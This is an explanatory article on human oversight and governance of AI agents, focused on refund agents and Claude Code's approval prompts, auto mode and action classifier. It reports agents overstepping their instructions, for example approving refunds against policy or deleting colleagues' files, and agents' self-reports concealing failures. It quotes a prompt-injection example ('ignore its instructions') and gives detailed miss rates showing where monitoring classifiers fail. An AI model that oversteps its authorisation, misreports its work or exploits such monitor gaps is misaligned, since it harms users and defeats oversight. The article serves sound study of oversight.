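# Human oversight and internal governance of generative and agentic AI in organisations

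## What human oversight and model governance mean inside an organisation

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means at least one person supervises an AI system and has the authority to change what it does or undo its effects. Organisations apply it to generative AI, which produces text, code or other content on request, and increasingly to AI agents. An AI agent plans and carries out several steps to reach an assigned goal, using tools for tasks such as running commands or sending messages. Model governance is the wider set of internal rules, roles and records that an organisation uses to approve, test, monitor and retire its AI systems.

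Lawmakers rely heavily on human oversight and model governance, and the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. However, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on whether people catch the errors of automated systems and finds mixed results.

### Where a person can act

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the order, compares the claim with the refund policy, pays the money back and sends a reply. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends agents for this kind of work because refund decisions involve exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. The guide also gives an example of an attack, in which someone tells the agent to ignore its instructions and pay out $1,000. Things also go wrong without an attacker. According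 to the news site Digital Today, IBM vice president Suja Viswesan described a real customer service agent that ignored the company's policy and approved refunds by itself.

A person can step into this process at six points. Before any customer writes, a manager can set limits, such as a maximum amount per refund. If a faulty product produces 400 claims at once, the agent can draft a plan for the whole batch and a person can correct it before any refunds are paid. The software can also hold each payment until someone approves it. OpenAI's developer page *Guardrails and human review* describes such a hold for a tool that cancels orders. When the model tries to cancel an order, the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the cancellation. Alternatively, a supervisor can watch refunds go out and stop the agent when something looks odd. Once a case is finished, an employee can review it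 and try to recover a wrong payment. Weeks later, an auditor can check a sample of closed cases, which is too late to help most of those customers but may lead the manager to change the limits.

Practice among software developers looks similar. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents and found that they set controls beforehand, planned with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed its work afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, so the findings reflect skilled early users and may not apply well to an ordinary support desk.

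A system has a human in the loop when its actions or decisions take effect only after a person approves them, and a human on the loop when it acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt or reverse what it does. The refund agent can work under both arrangements at once, holding large payments for approval and sending small ones immediately while a supervisor watches.

People tend to move from approving an agent's actions to monitoring it and interrupting when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as a sign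 of active monitoring. That may be right, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many errors passed without an interruption.

### How governance places the checks

Governance starts with an inventory of every AI system in use, its purpose and the tools it can reach. An agent that a support team set up on a trial account and never entered in the inventory will get no checks. Each entry needs a risk tier, which determines how strict the controls are, and a named owner who answers for the system and may switch it off. Before launching a refund agent, for example, staff test it on old cases whose correct outcome they know. Validation, an established discipline in banking, is the testing of a model for its intended use by people independent of those who built or chose it. After launch, staff monitor figures such as the daily refund total and the number of complaints. For incident handling,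 the organisation decides in advance who stops the agent, who contacts customers and who looks for the cause. Retiring the agent means keeping its records and withdrawing its access, because an abandoned agent that still holds a key to the payment system remains a danger.

The risk tier does most to decide where people go. OpenAI advises rating every tool low, medium or high according to whether it only reads data or also changes it, how reversible its actions are, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The rating can then trigger an automatic pause or a handover to a person. A shop might arrive at something like this:

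| Action | Risk | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Low: reads data only | Later audit of a sample |
| Refund up to $100 | Medium: small sum, hard to recover | A supervisor watches and can stop the agent |
| Refund above $100 | High: larger loss | A person approves each payment |
| Change a customer's bank details | High: opens the way to fraud | None needed, as the agent lacks this tool |

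Setting the approval threshold is also a staffing decision. Suppose the shop pays 1,000 refunds a day and 80 exceed the $100 threshold. At three minutes each, approvals take four hours a day. If the manager lowers the threshold to $20 and 600 refunds need approval, approvals take 30 hours a day, and the shop must hire people or accept hastier checks. The agent's accuracy is a poor guide to the number of reviewers it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one required 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

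### Four conditions for effective oversight

A check in the right place can still fail. Oversight is effective when it finds real errors and stops or corrects them. Sterz and colleagues hold that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and they argue that a person can do this if and only if four conditions hold.

The person needs causal power, meaning the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. For the refund reviewer, pressing "reject" must stop the payment. If the payment goes out when the agent submits the case and the button only adds a note to the file, the reviewer has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. A button that does stop the payment but works for only two seconds gives the reviewer little more power.

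Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Our reviewer needs the order history, the policy and the customer's photograph of the broken item. If the screen shows only the agent's summary ("item damaged, customer eligible"), the reviewer can judge whether the summary is coherent, which it usually will be, but not whether it is correct.

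Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through with it. It requires attention as well as freedom from pressure. Someone who is exhausted, or whose work is so uneventful that their mind wanders, lacks self-control even if the screen and controls are well designed.

The last condition, fitting intentions, requires the person to want to reduce the risk. A reviewer who gets a bonus for every closed case has a reason to approve, while one whose department must cut refund costs has a reason to turn down valid claims. Even accountability can backfire, because a reviewer who has to file a report after each override may let a doubtful refund through to avoid writing it.

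On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. A company that names an employee as responsible for refunds but gives them a button that does nothing has therefore assigned blame without providing the means to avoid it. *Don't blame me* (2026) offers some experimental support for a link between power and knowledge. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. This finding concerns how overseers feel and does not show how many errors they catch.

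Sterz and colleagues deliberately keep words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different degrees of control, and they do not settle how effective oversight must be. The conditions are most useful for finding weaknesses, including those outside the interface. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects them to the design of the overseer's job, in particular to autonomy, a stimulating task and work the person finds meaningful.

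### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong or other evidence contradicts it. When a system is nearly always right, it is rational to spend one's attention elsewhere, so laziness is not the main cause. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit hardens into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Seeing the agent's verdict before the customer's file adds to the bias, because the reviewer then tends to notice the facts that fit the verdict. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people could form their own view before seeing the machine's answer, but at the refund desk this would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

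In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) identified a deeper problem in chemical plants and on flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. It also requires knowing what the process is doing at that moment, which takes time to work out; operators of manually run plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this. Since a takeover usually means that something unusual has happened, the operator needs more skill than average, but lack of practice has left them with less. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

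Monitoring is no easier. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

The half-hour limit does not apply neatly to a refund reviewer, who works through a steady queue of cases rather than watching a motionless dial. But the argument about skill applies fairly well. The shop's first reviewers used to decide refunds themselves and know what a forged receipt looks like, while their successors will have seen mostly the agent's conclusions. This loss of the ability to do or judge a task after a machine has taken it over is called deskilling. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies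 Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and also argues that overseeing them itself wears down the abilities that oversight requires. It is a position paper, and it describes the evidence on agents as still emerging.

### Why agents are harder to oversee

A conventional system that scores refund claims for fraud produces one number per claim for its overseer to check. A chatbot produces a page of text, often with no single correct answer to compare it with. An agent also takes a chain of actions, and later steps can look sound even when an earlier one was wrong. For example, an agent that opens the wrong customer's order in step two may still follow the policy perfectly in the remaining steps. Small error rates also compound, so an agent that gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time, with independent errors, completes only about 82% of its cases without a mistake.

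Agents also produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent's account of its own work can be misleading and may conceal a failure. Requiring approval at every step can cause approval fatigue, where people pay less attention after being asked to approve many mostly harmless actions. In Anthropic's data from outside customers, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The company attributes this partly to step-by-step approval becoming less practical as the number of steps grows. Many organisations avoid the problem by keeping runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before someone intervenes.

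Reviewing the result afterwards is no safeguard when an action can't be undone. Anthropic's model Claude classified 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls, or about 8,000, as irreversible. A typical example is sending an email to a customer.

Better displays of an agent's work do not necessarily make human oversight more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies and found that people reading an agent's record of its steps missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and became more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

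### Proof that a check happened and proof that it worked

Most organisations have an approval log with names and times, which shows that somebody clicked but not that they read what they approved. Visible effort doesn't prove that a review was effective either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), the 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, yet never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed level across tasks while their success at finding defects varied widely, so asking them how sure they were would not have helped. Similarly, if the refund reviewer rejects nothing for a month, the agent may have made no mistakes or the reviewer may have missed them all. This is a problem for any company that plans to relax approvals once it trusts the agent.

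Seeded errors distinguish between the two explanations. These are known mistakes that someone places in a system's output to measure whether the reviewer catches them. Suppose the shop adds 50 refunds that break the policy to the queue, with a safeguard so that no money is paid out, and the reviewer stops 35. The miss rate, the share of errors let through, is 30%. If the agent makes 200 real mistakes in a month and the planted ones resemble them, about 60 wrong refunds will get past the reviewer. A single round of 50 gives only a rough estimate, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%.

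Mitchell and colleagues propose that when a reviewer misses planted flaws, employers treat it as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a change of task or retraining. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes applying the method to a whole chain of control, by counting the planted flaws that neither the automatic monitors nor the human reviewers identify. This matters wherever software decides which cases a person sees, because reviewers cannot catch flaws in cases they are never shown.

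The share of errors a reviewer catches depends on how much the reviewer can check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer examined financial drafts with seeded errors and could look up a limited number of lines in the original accounts. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Human reviewers may behave differently, but an organisation that gives reviewers ten minutes per case in a test and one minute in daily work has no reason to expect the same miss rate.

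Planted errors also test only for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, and they can change the reviewer's behaviour. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A refund reviewer who expects traps may reject sound claims, so the shop also has to measure the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks.

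## Approving a coding agent's commands one by one

When a developer asks Claude Code to repair a failing test, the agent searches the project, edits a file, runs the test, installs a missing package and runs the test again. Under the product's original default setting, a person had to approve every file edit and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The agent could read files inside the project without approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an outside survey of deployed agents, classifies Claude Code as read-only until the user approves other actions.

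Approving commands one by one gives the developer real causal power, because a refusal stops a command before it does anything. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) concedes that developers have to make dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Many responded by switching prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run unasked. Some 5% let every command run, and another 43% had rules so broad that Anthropic considers them essentially equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts disabled altogether.

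### What a high approval rate can show

Users who still saw approval prompts accepted nearly all of them. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and by August the company's figure was 97%. Anthropic attributes the high acceptance rate to approval fatigue.

The approval rate alone can't establish this, because most of the commands that a coding agent proposes are safe. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, which is more than real users do. A reviewer who refuses 30 of the 1,000 approves 97%, whether or not the dangerous command is among those 30. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because careful reviewers would approve more commands if the agent proposed fewer bad ones.

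Anthropic offers a more telling comparison. Claude Code can also present a plan of what it intends to do before it changes any files, and users reject 39% of these plans. The same people evidently do push back when they care about the question and can follow it. But a plan contains many choices, and a developer may reasonably want to change one of them, whereas a command that runs the tests seldom has anything to change. Some of the gap between 39% and 3% would therefore exist even if users read every prompt attentively.

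Being willing to reject an agent's plans does not guarantee independent judgement either. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. On questions with more than one reasonable answer, the option the agent favoured was chosen at random, and the analysts went with it 86% of the time. Those choices were not necessarily mistakes, but they suggest that people who believe they are making the decisions may be adopting many of them from the agent.

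### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic used a seeded error to test whether people refuse the commands they should. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

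The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to the action classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each of the agent's actions before it runs. It blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining cells of this table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
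| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having these testers review the commands that the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, about 5%. They would have stopped about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's.

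The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in Claude Code, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points rather than tracking the same people as they tire. People who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the drop may reflect who was still clicking by then. Fatigue is also only part of the problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Rest breaks could at best have brought later performance back to that level.

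The testers had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs and a wrong click had no consequences for them. Developers presumably read a command more closely when it could affect their own production database. Other features of the study may have helped the testers. They knew they were being observed, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real agent's harmful command often looks like reasonable problem-solving. The obvious danger may have helped the classifier too.

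Anthropic commissioned the study, published the results on its own blog and sells the product that performed better. It reports no false alarm rate from the experiment for either reviewer, which is a serious gap because a reviewer that blocks everything would score 100%. Still, the difference is hard to explain away, since developers working on their own code would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier. The result is good evidence about people who click through prompts during a long session, but weak evidence about an engineer who stops to examine one command before a release.

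### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's other comparison uses real work, where users did have something to lose. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only those from account holders who had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. An AI model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could exclude harm that users had requested.

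Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for. Among flagged sessions in auto mode, where the classifier answers in place of the user, the share was 2.4%. The share was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have produced more serious harm per session overall, despite its lower percentage. In May and June, users also had to turn auto mode on themselves, and those who did may have been more skilled or may have kept it away from delicate systems. But auto mode encourages longer sessions, which leave more room for something to go wrong, so a comparison by session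 puts it at a disadvantage. The data are consistent with auto mode being no worse than the approval prompts as people actually used them, but they can't show that the classifier caused the difference.

### How the action classifier decides

Suppose a developer tells Claude Code to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), an example from Anthropic's internal incident log. The agent first lists the branches. This runs without reaching the classifier because read-only actions are on a list of safe actions. Edits to most files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the developer can restore the old text from version control. Users and administrators can add their own rules to always allow, question or forbid a command. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let almost anything run.

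The agent next issues a command that deletes a batch of branches on the shared server. No rule covers this, so the command goes to the classifier's fast filter. The filter outputs yes or no, without any reasoning, and is instructed to block a command if uncertain. Most commands pass this filter and run immediately.

The deletion doesn't pass the first check, so the classifier runs a slower second one on the same material, this time reasoning before it answers. It compares the command with the rules on what to block, then with the permitted exceptions, and then with what the user authorised. Under Anthropic's instructions, anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The classifier blocks the command because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to undo, and the developer may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

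When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the developer gets approval prompts again. If nobody is there to answer, the blocked action doesn't run.

The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands. When the company tried leaving both in, the classifier did worse on real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. A human approver lacks this protection, because the agent's account of its work is on the same screen as the approval prompt. However, the restriction can also hide information the classifier needs. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job by its number,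 for example, the classifier may be unable to tell whose job it is.

### Ten dangerous commands in 10,000

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the slower check reduced this to 0.4%. But the slower check also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had attempted something dangerous beyond its instructions. This is because it reviews only the commands that the filter stopped, so it can release a dangerous command but can't catch one that the filter let through.

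Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine cases, and with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample, so the classifier's performance on them is unknown. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed change, and the classifier treated that as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

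Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then. In a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate for ordinary work.

An organisation can get a rough idea of what these rates mean by applying them to 10,000 commands, of which ten are dangerous:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught | Dangerous commands let through | Harmless commands blocked |
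|---|---|---|---|
| Average tester in the study | 1.4 | 8.6 | Not reported |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 0.5 | 9.5 | Not reported |
| Classifier, rates from March | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |
| Classifier, catch rate from the study | 8.9 | 1.1 | Not reported |

The rows come from different test sets. The testers faced planted commands that were clearly dangerous, the March miss rate comes from 52 real cases of overreach, and the false alarm rate comes from the everyday work of one company's staff. The proportion of ten in 10,000 is an assumption. Readers can therefore use the table to compare rough magnitudes, but the difference between the two classifier rows is too small to be meaningful.

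At five seconds per prompt, approving 10,000 commands by hand takes almost 14 hours. At the March rates, the classifier blocks about 48 of them, and roughly one in six of those is truly dangerous. People can stay attentive far more easily when reviewing this short queue than when reviewing one where only one command in a thousand is dangerous. However, a person who reviews only the blocked commands cannot catch the one or two dangerous commands that the classifier lets through.

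The number of commands a reviewer blocks is no better proof that it works than the number it approves. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May contained at least one block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier works. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 25 harmless commands has nearly a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto's figure could therefore be much the same even if its agents had never attempted anything dangerous.

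### Commands outside what the user meant

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a far higher miss rate, 81%, on deliberately ambiguous requests. They attribute the difference to the kind of work they tested. A later experiment helps to explain why ambiguity leads to so many misses.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 routine operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say whose. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and the permission classifier approved.

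Claude Code's classifier let through 13 of 24 out-of-scope commands and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. Codex let through 78 of 84 out-of-scope commands, and Qwen Code let through 28 of 35. None of the three blocked out-of-scope commands significantly more often than permitted ones. Claude Code's verdicts were also unstable. When the researchers resubmitted its 24 out-of-scope commands twice more, the classifier let through 10 the first time and 16 the second. Using stronger models from the same companies didn't reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code.

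The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 forbidden commands, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, such as only the files in the development area that belong to a named person and component. On the same commands, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false alarm rate from 42% to 2%. The other two products still let through between 20% and 26% of the forbidden commands. Codex sometimes identified a command as unauthorised by the user but approved it anyway because the damage looked limited.

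These rates are consistent with Anthropic's 17% because the benchmark's requests are deliberately ambiguous, and an action such as deleting a colleague's old test file can breach the agent's scope without causing serious harm. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions often won't be.

The best argument in the findings for asking a person is that the developer knows whose files they meant, which the classifier can only infer. But a prompt at each command is a poor way to get this knowledge, since the developer would have to notice the owner's name in one prompt after dozens of others. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the limits stated in one sentence at the start, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden command in 384 runs. That sentence was more effective than any of the classifiers. This also gives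 the 39% of rejected plans practical significance, because developers already read carefully at the planning stage and can say then what is off limits.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users had begun to move away from individual approvals before Anthropic made auto mode the default. Anthropic's autonomy study from February 2026, six months before that change, found that they both approved actions automatically and interrupted the agent more often than newcomers. Those who approved automatically had therefore chosen to do so.

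The two trends fit together. Newcomers who approve each step have little need to interrupt because they can refuse the next prompt, while users who let the agent run have to step in to stop it. The most common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger and concerned keeping the work on course. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

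Watching also becomes harder as turns grow longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough for anyone to follow. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, which exceeds Bainbridge's half-hour limit for watching an uneventful display.

The agent can reduce its overseer's burden by stopping to ask. On the most demanding tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it asked the user to choose between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval before acting. Anthropic counts this habit as a safeguard. Auto mode partly works against it, since according to Anthropic's documentation the mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. The benefit of fewer questions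 looks doubtful after the experiment by Yang and colleagues, because a well-timed question about scope supplies the information that the classifier lacks.

### Which approvals to keep

The argument for letting a classifier handle most approvals is that people have limited attention, and a prompt for every test run uses it up on commands that almost never matter. Constant prompts also tempt people to switch off every check, and Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were moving towards doing so. In February Anthropic had already argued that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, because this creates friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to hold this view. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode propose about 25% more code changes, though early adopters may differ from other teams, and the number of changes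 doesn't measure their quality.

Supporters of human approval can reply that prompts show developers what the agent is doing while they can still stop it. A shared classifier also concentrates risk, because a blind spot in a model that thousands of companies use lets the same mistake through at all of them, whereas a tired developer's lapse affects one company.

For routine commands, the evidence favours the classifier even when heavily discounted for who produced it, because the realistic alternative is a person clicking "yes" or a setting with no checks at all. For dangerous and rare commands, Anthropic itself recommends human review. In March the company wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who approves every action carefully, and that it was not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure." In August it still advised users to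 review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The study's 13.6% figure is no reason to ignore this advice, because it describes people working through a stream of prompts on someone else's code. An expert who receives five important requests a day has a much easier job.

Companies can write this division of labour into Claude Code's settings. An "ask" rule makes Claude Code ask for approval before running the chosen commands, even in auto mode, and a "deny" rule blocks them in every mode. These rules are more dependable than an instruction typed into the conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've checked". The classifier applies such instructions, but it rereads them from the conversation each time, so they can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session.

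Companies that keep Claude Code's default settings now generally get automatic approval of commands. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview for its Team plan on March 24, 2026 and opened it to all users on July 10, according to the updated *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan and through every cloud provider, according to a check dated November 12 in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions still start with manual approval if they run without a person present or if the organisation uses the configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health data. Administrators can also turn auto mode off.

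The change also affects people who aren't programmers. On October 22 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week, and that it would email the administrators of large companies before changing their default. The evidence about dangerous commands comes only from Claude Code. Someone who uses an agent to send emails or rearrange documents faces different risks, which Anthropic's published error rates don't cover.

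By default, the classifier stops the agent from merging a proposed code change that no human has approved, but people can choose to allow it. At the self-driving company Nuro, agents in auto mode work through the night and leave finished changes for engineers to review in the morning.

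## Reviewing a coding agent's finished work

Engineers at Nuro, for example, review in the morning the changes an agent made overnight. Reviewers at this stage can't stop commands the agent has already run, but they can keep its code out of the product. They have more time than someone answering approval prompts, but far more to read. The agent has usually already run the project's tests and fixed whatever made them fail, so the remaining errors are mostly ones the tests don't cover.

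### How developers oversee agents

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 described what they do before, during and after an agent's run.

Before a run, developers decide how much the agent may do alone, list forbidden actions and write standing instructions that explain the project. One developer constantly revised their instruction file and considered it the most important part of the setup, while another mostly kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control whatever they configured. One worked with an agent that another team had installed and had no say in which model it used.

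Planning with the agent took more effort. Developers corrected its draft plan, split the job into pieces small enough to test separately and sometimes wrote the central lines of code themselves. They found it hard to judge how much to spell out. One gave the example of a route from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent that takes this literally writes code with a fixed stop at T, whereas a programmer would see that the length of the stop should be adjustable.

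Participants rarely monitored agents live. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked, and they noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Redirecting an agent that had gone off course often failed, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. The researchers suspect that people skipped monitoring because they handed over small tasks that finished quickly. If so, skipping it may not suit agents that work through the night.

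Participants talked most about reviewing the agent's work after it had finished. How closely they read the code depended on how it would be used. One developer read and approved every line that would join a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on someone knowing exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Unfamiliar code is slow to read, and a developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size first had to spend quite some time understanding the code. Each correction also requires another review, since the agent may have changed other parts of the code while fixing the fault.

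### Shortcuts in review

Developers coped with the volume by checking something easier than the code. Many read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Others relied on test results, or skimmed summaries, function names and diagrams that they had asked the agent to draw. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, had released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit." Another asked two agents the same question and felt safer when the answers agreed.

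These shortcuts can mislead developers. An agent can depart from its plan, and two agents can make the same mistake. A list of function names may reveal that a function is unnecessary, but not that it computes the wrong thing. Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations by people who cannot read everything. That fairly explains why developers use them, but interviews can't show how many errors each shortcut misses.

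Relying on tests is the most defensible of these shortcuts. One participant reasoned that if people take full responsibility for the test cases, and the specification captures everything the product needs, nobody has to read the source code. Tests run quickly, aren't affected by fatigue, and remain useful when the agent rewrites everything. But the argument holds only if the tests cover every requirement. *Looks Fine to Me* reports an experiment on what reviewers do when the tests are incomplete.

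### Code that passes its checks and is still wrong

The 36 participants, aged 19 to 35 and mostly intermediate Python programmers, worked on six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent delivered one correct solution, one that visibly failed the automatic checks and one with a silent defect, which was a deliberately planted error that passed those checks. The researchers had told participants at the start that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. After the first round they learned how their three solutions had done.

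In one task, the agent had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. Its code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. If a member pays $40 and gets $40 back, the balance should be zero, but the code gives $40. A reviewer who reruns the supplied example may see nothing wrong. Testing a cancelled charge addresses a real risk but won't reveal the defect, because the code handles cancellations correctly. To find it, the reviewer has to test a refund or read the line that processes it. They must then recognise that $40 is wrong, correct the code and rerun the test.

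Nine of 12 participants caught this defect, the highest rate for any task. Only one caught the defect in code meant to merge overlapping classes in the same room. The code wrongly merged classes that merely touched, so a class ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00 became one class. To find this, a reviewer would have to test two classes where one starts exactly when the other ends, or notice a "less than or equal to" that should have been a "less than".

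Across all tasks, participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 cases in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The researchers also traced how far each review got:

| What the participant did | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2, after feedback (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic checks | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
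| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 10 | 18 |

The last row includes one fix in each round that bypassed some of the earlier steps.

The rate of extra checking was 92% in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share of defects fixed nearly doubled. A manager who counted only whether people had done extra checking would have missed this improvement. Participants chose better tests in the second round and understood the results better. In the first round, four of the 15 people who had evidence of the defect in front of them failed to recognise it.

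The cause of the improvement is less clear, because no comparison group went without feedback. Practice may explain part of the gain, and suspicion probably helped too. One participant said that failing a task had made them think "there might be a trap in the questions." Developers at work rarely learn within the hour which defects they missed, so a team shouldn't expect the same improvement from telling people to be careful.

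### Who catches silent defects

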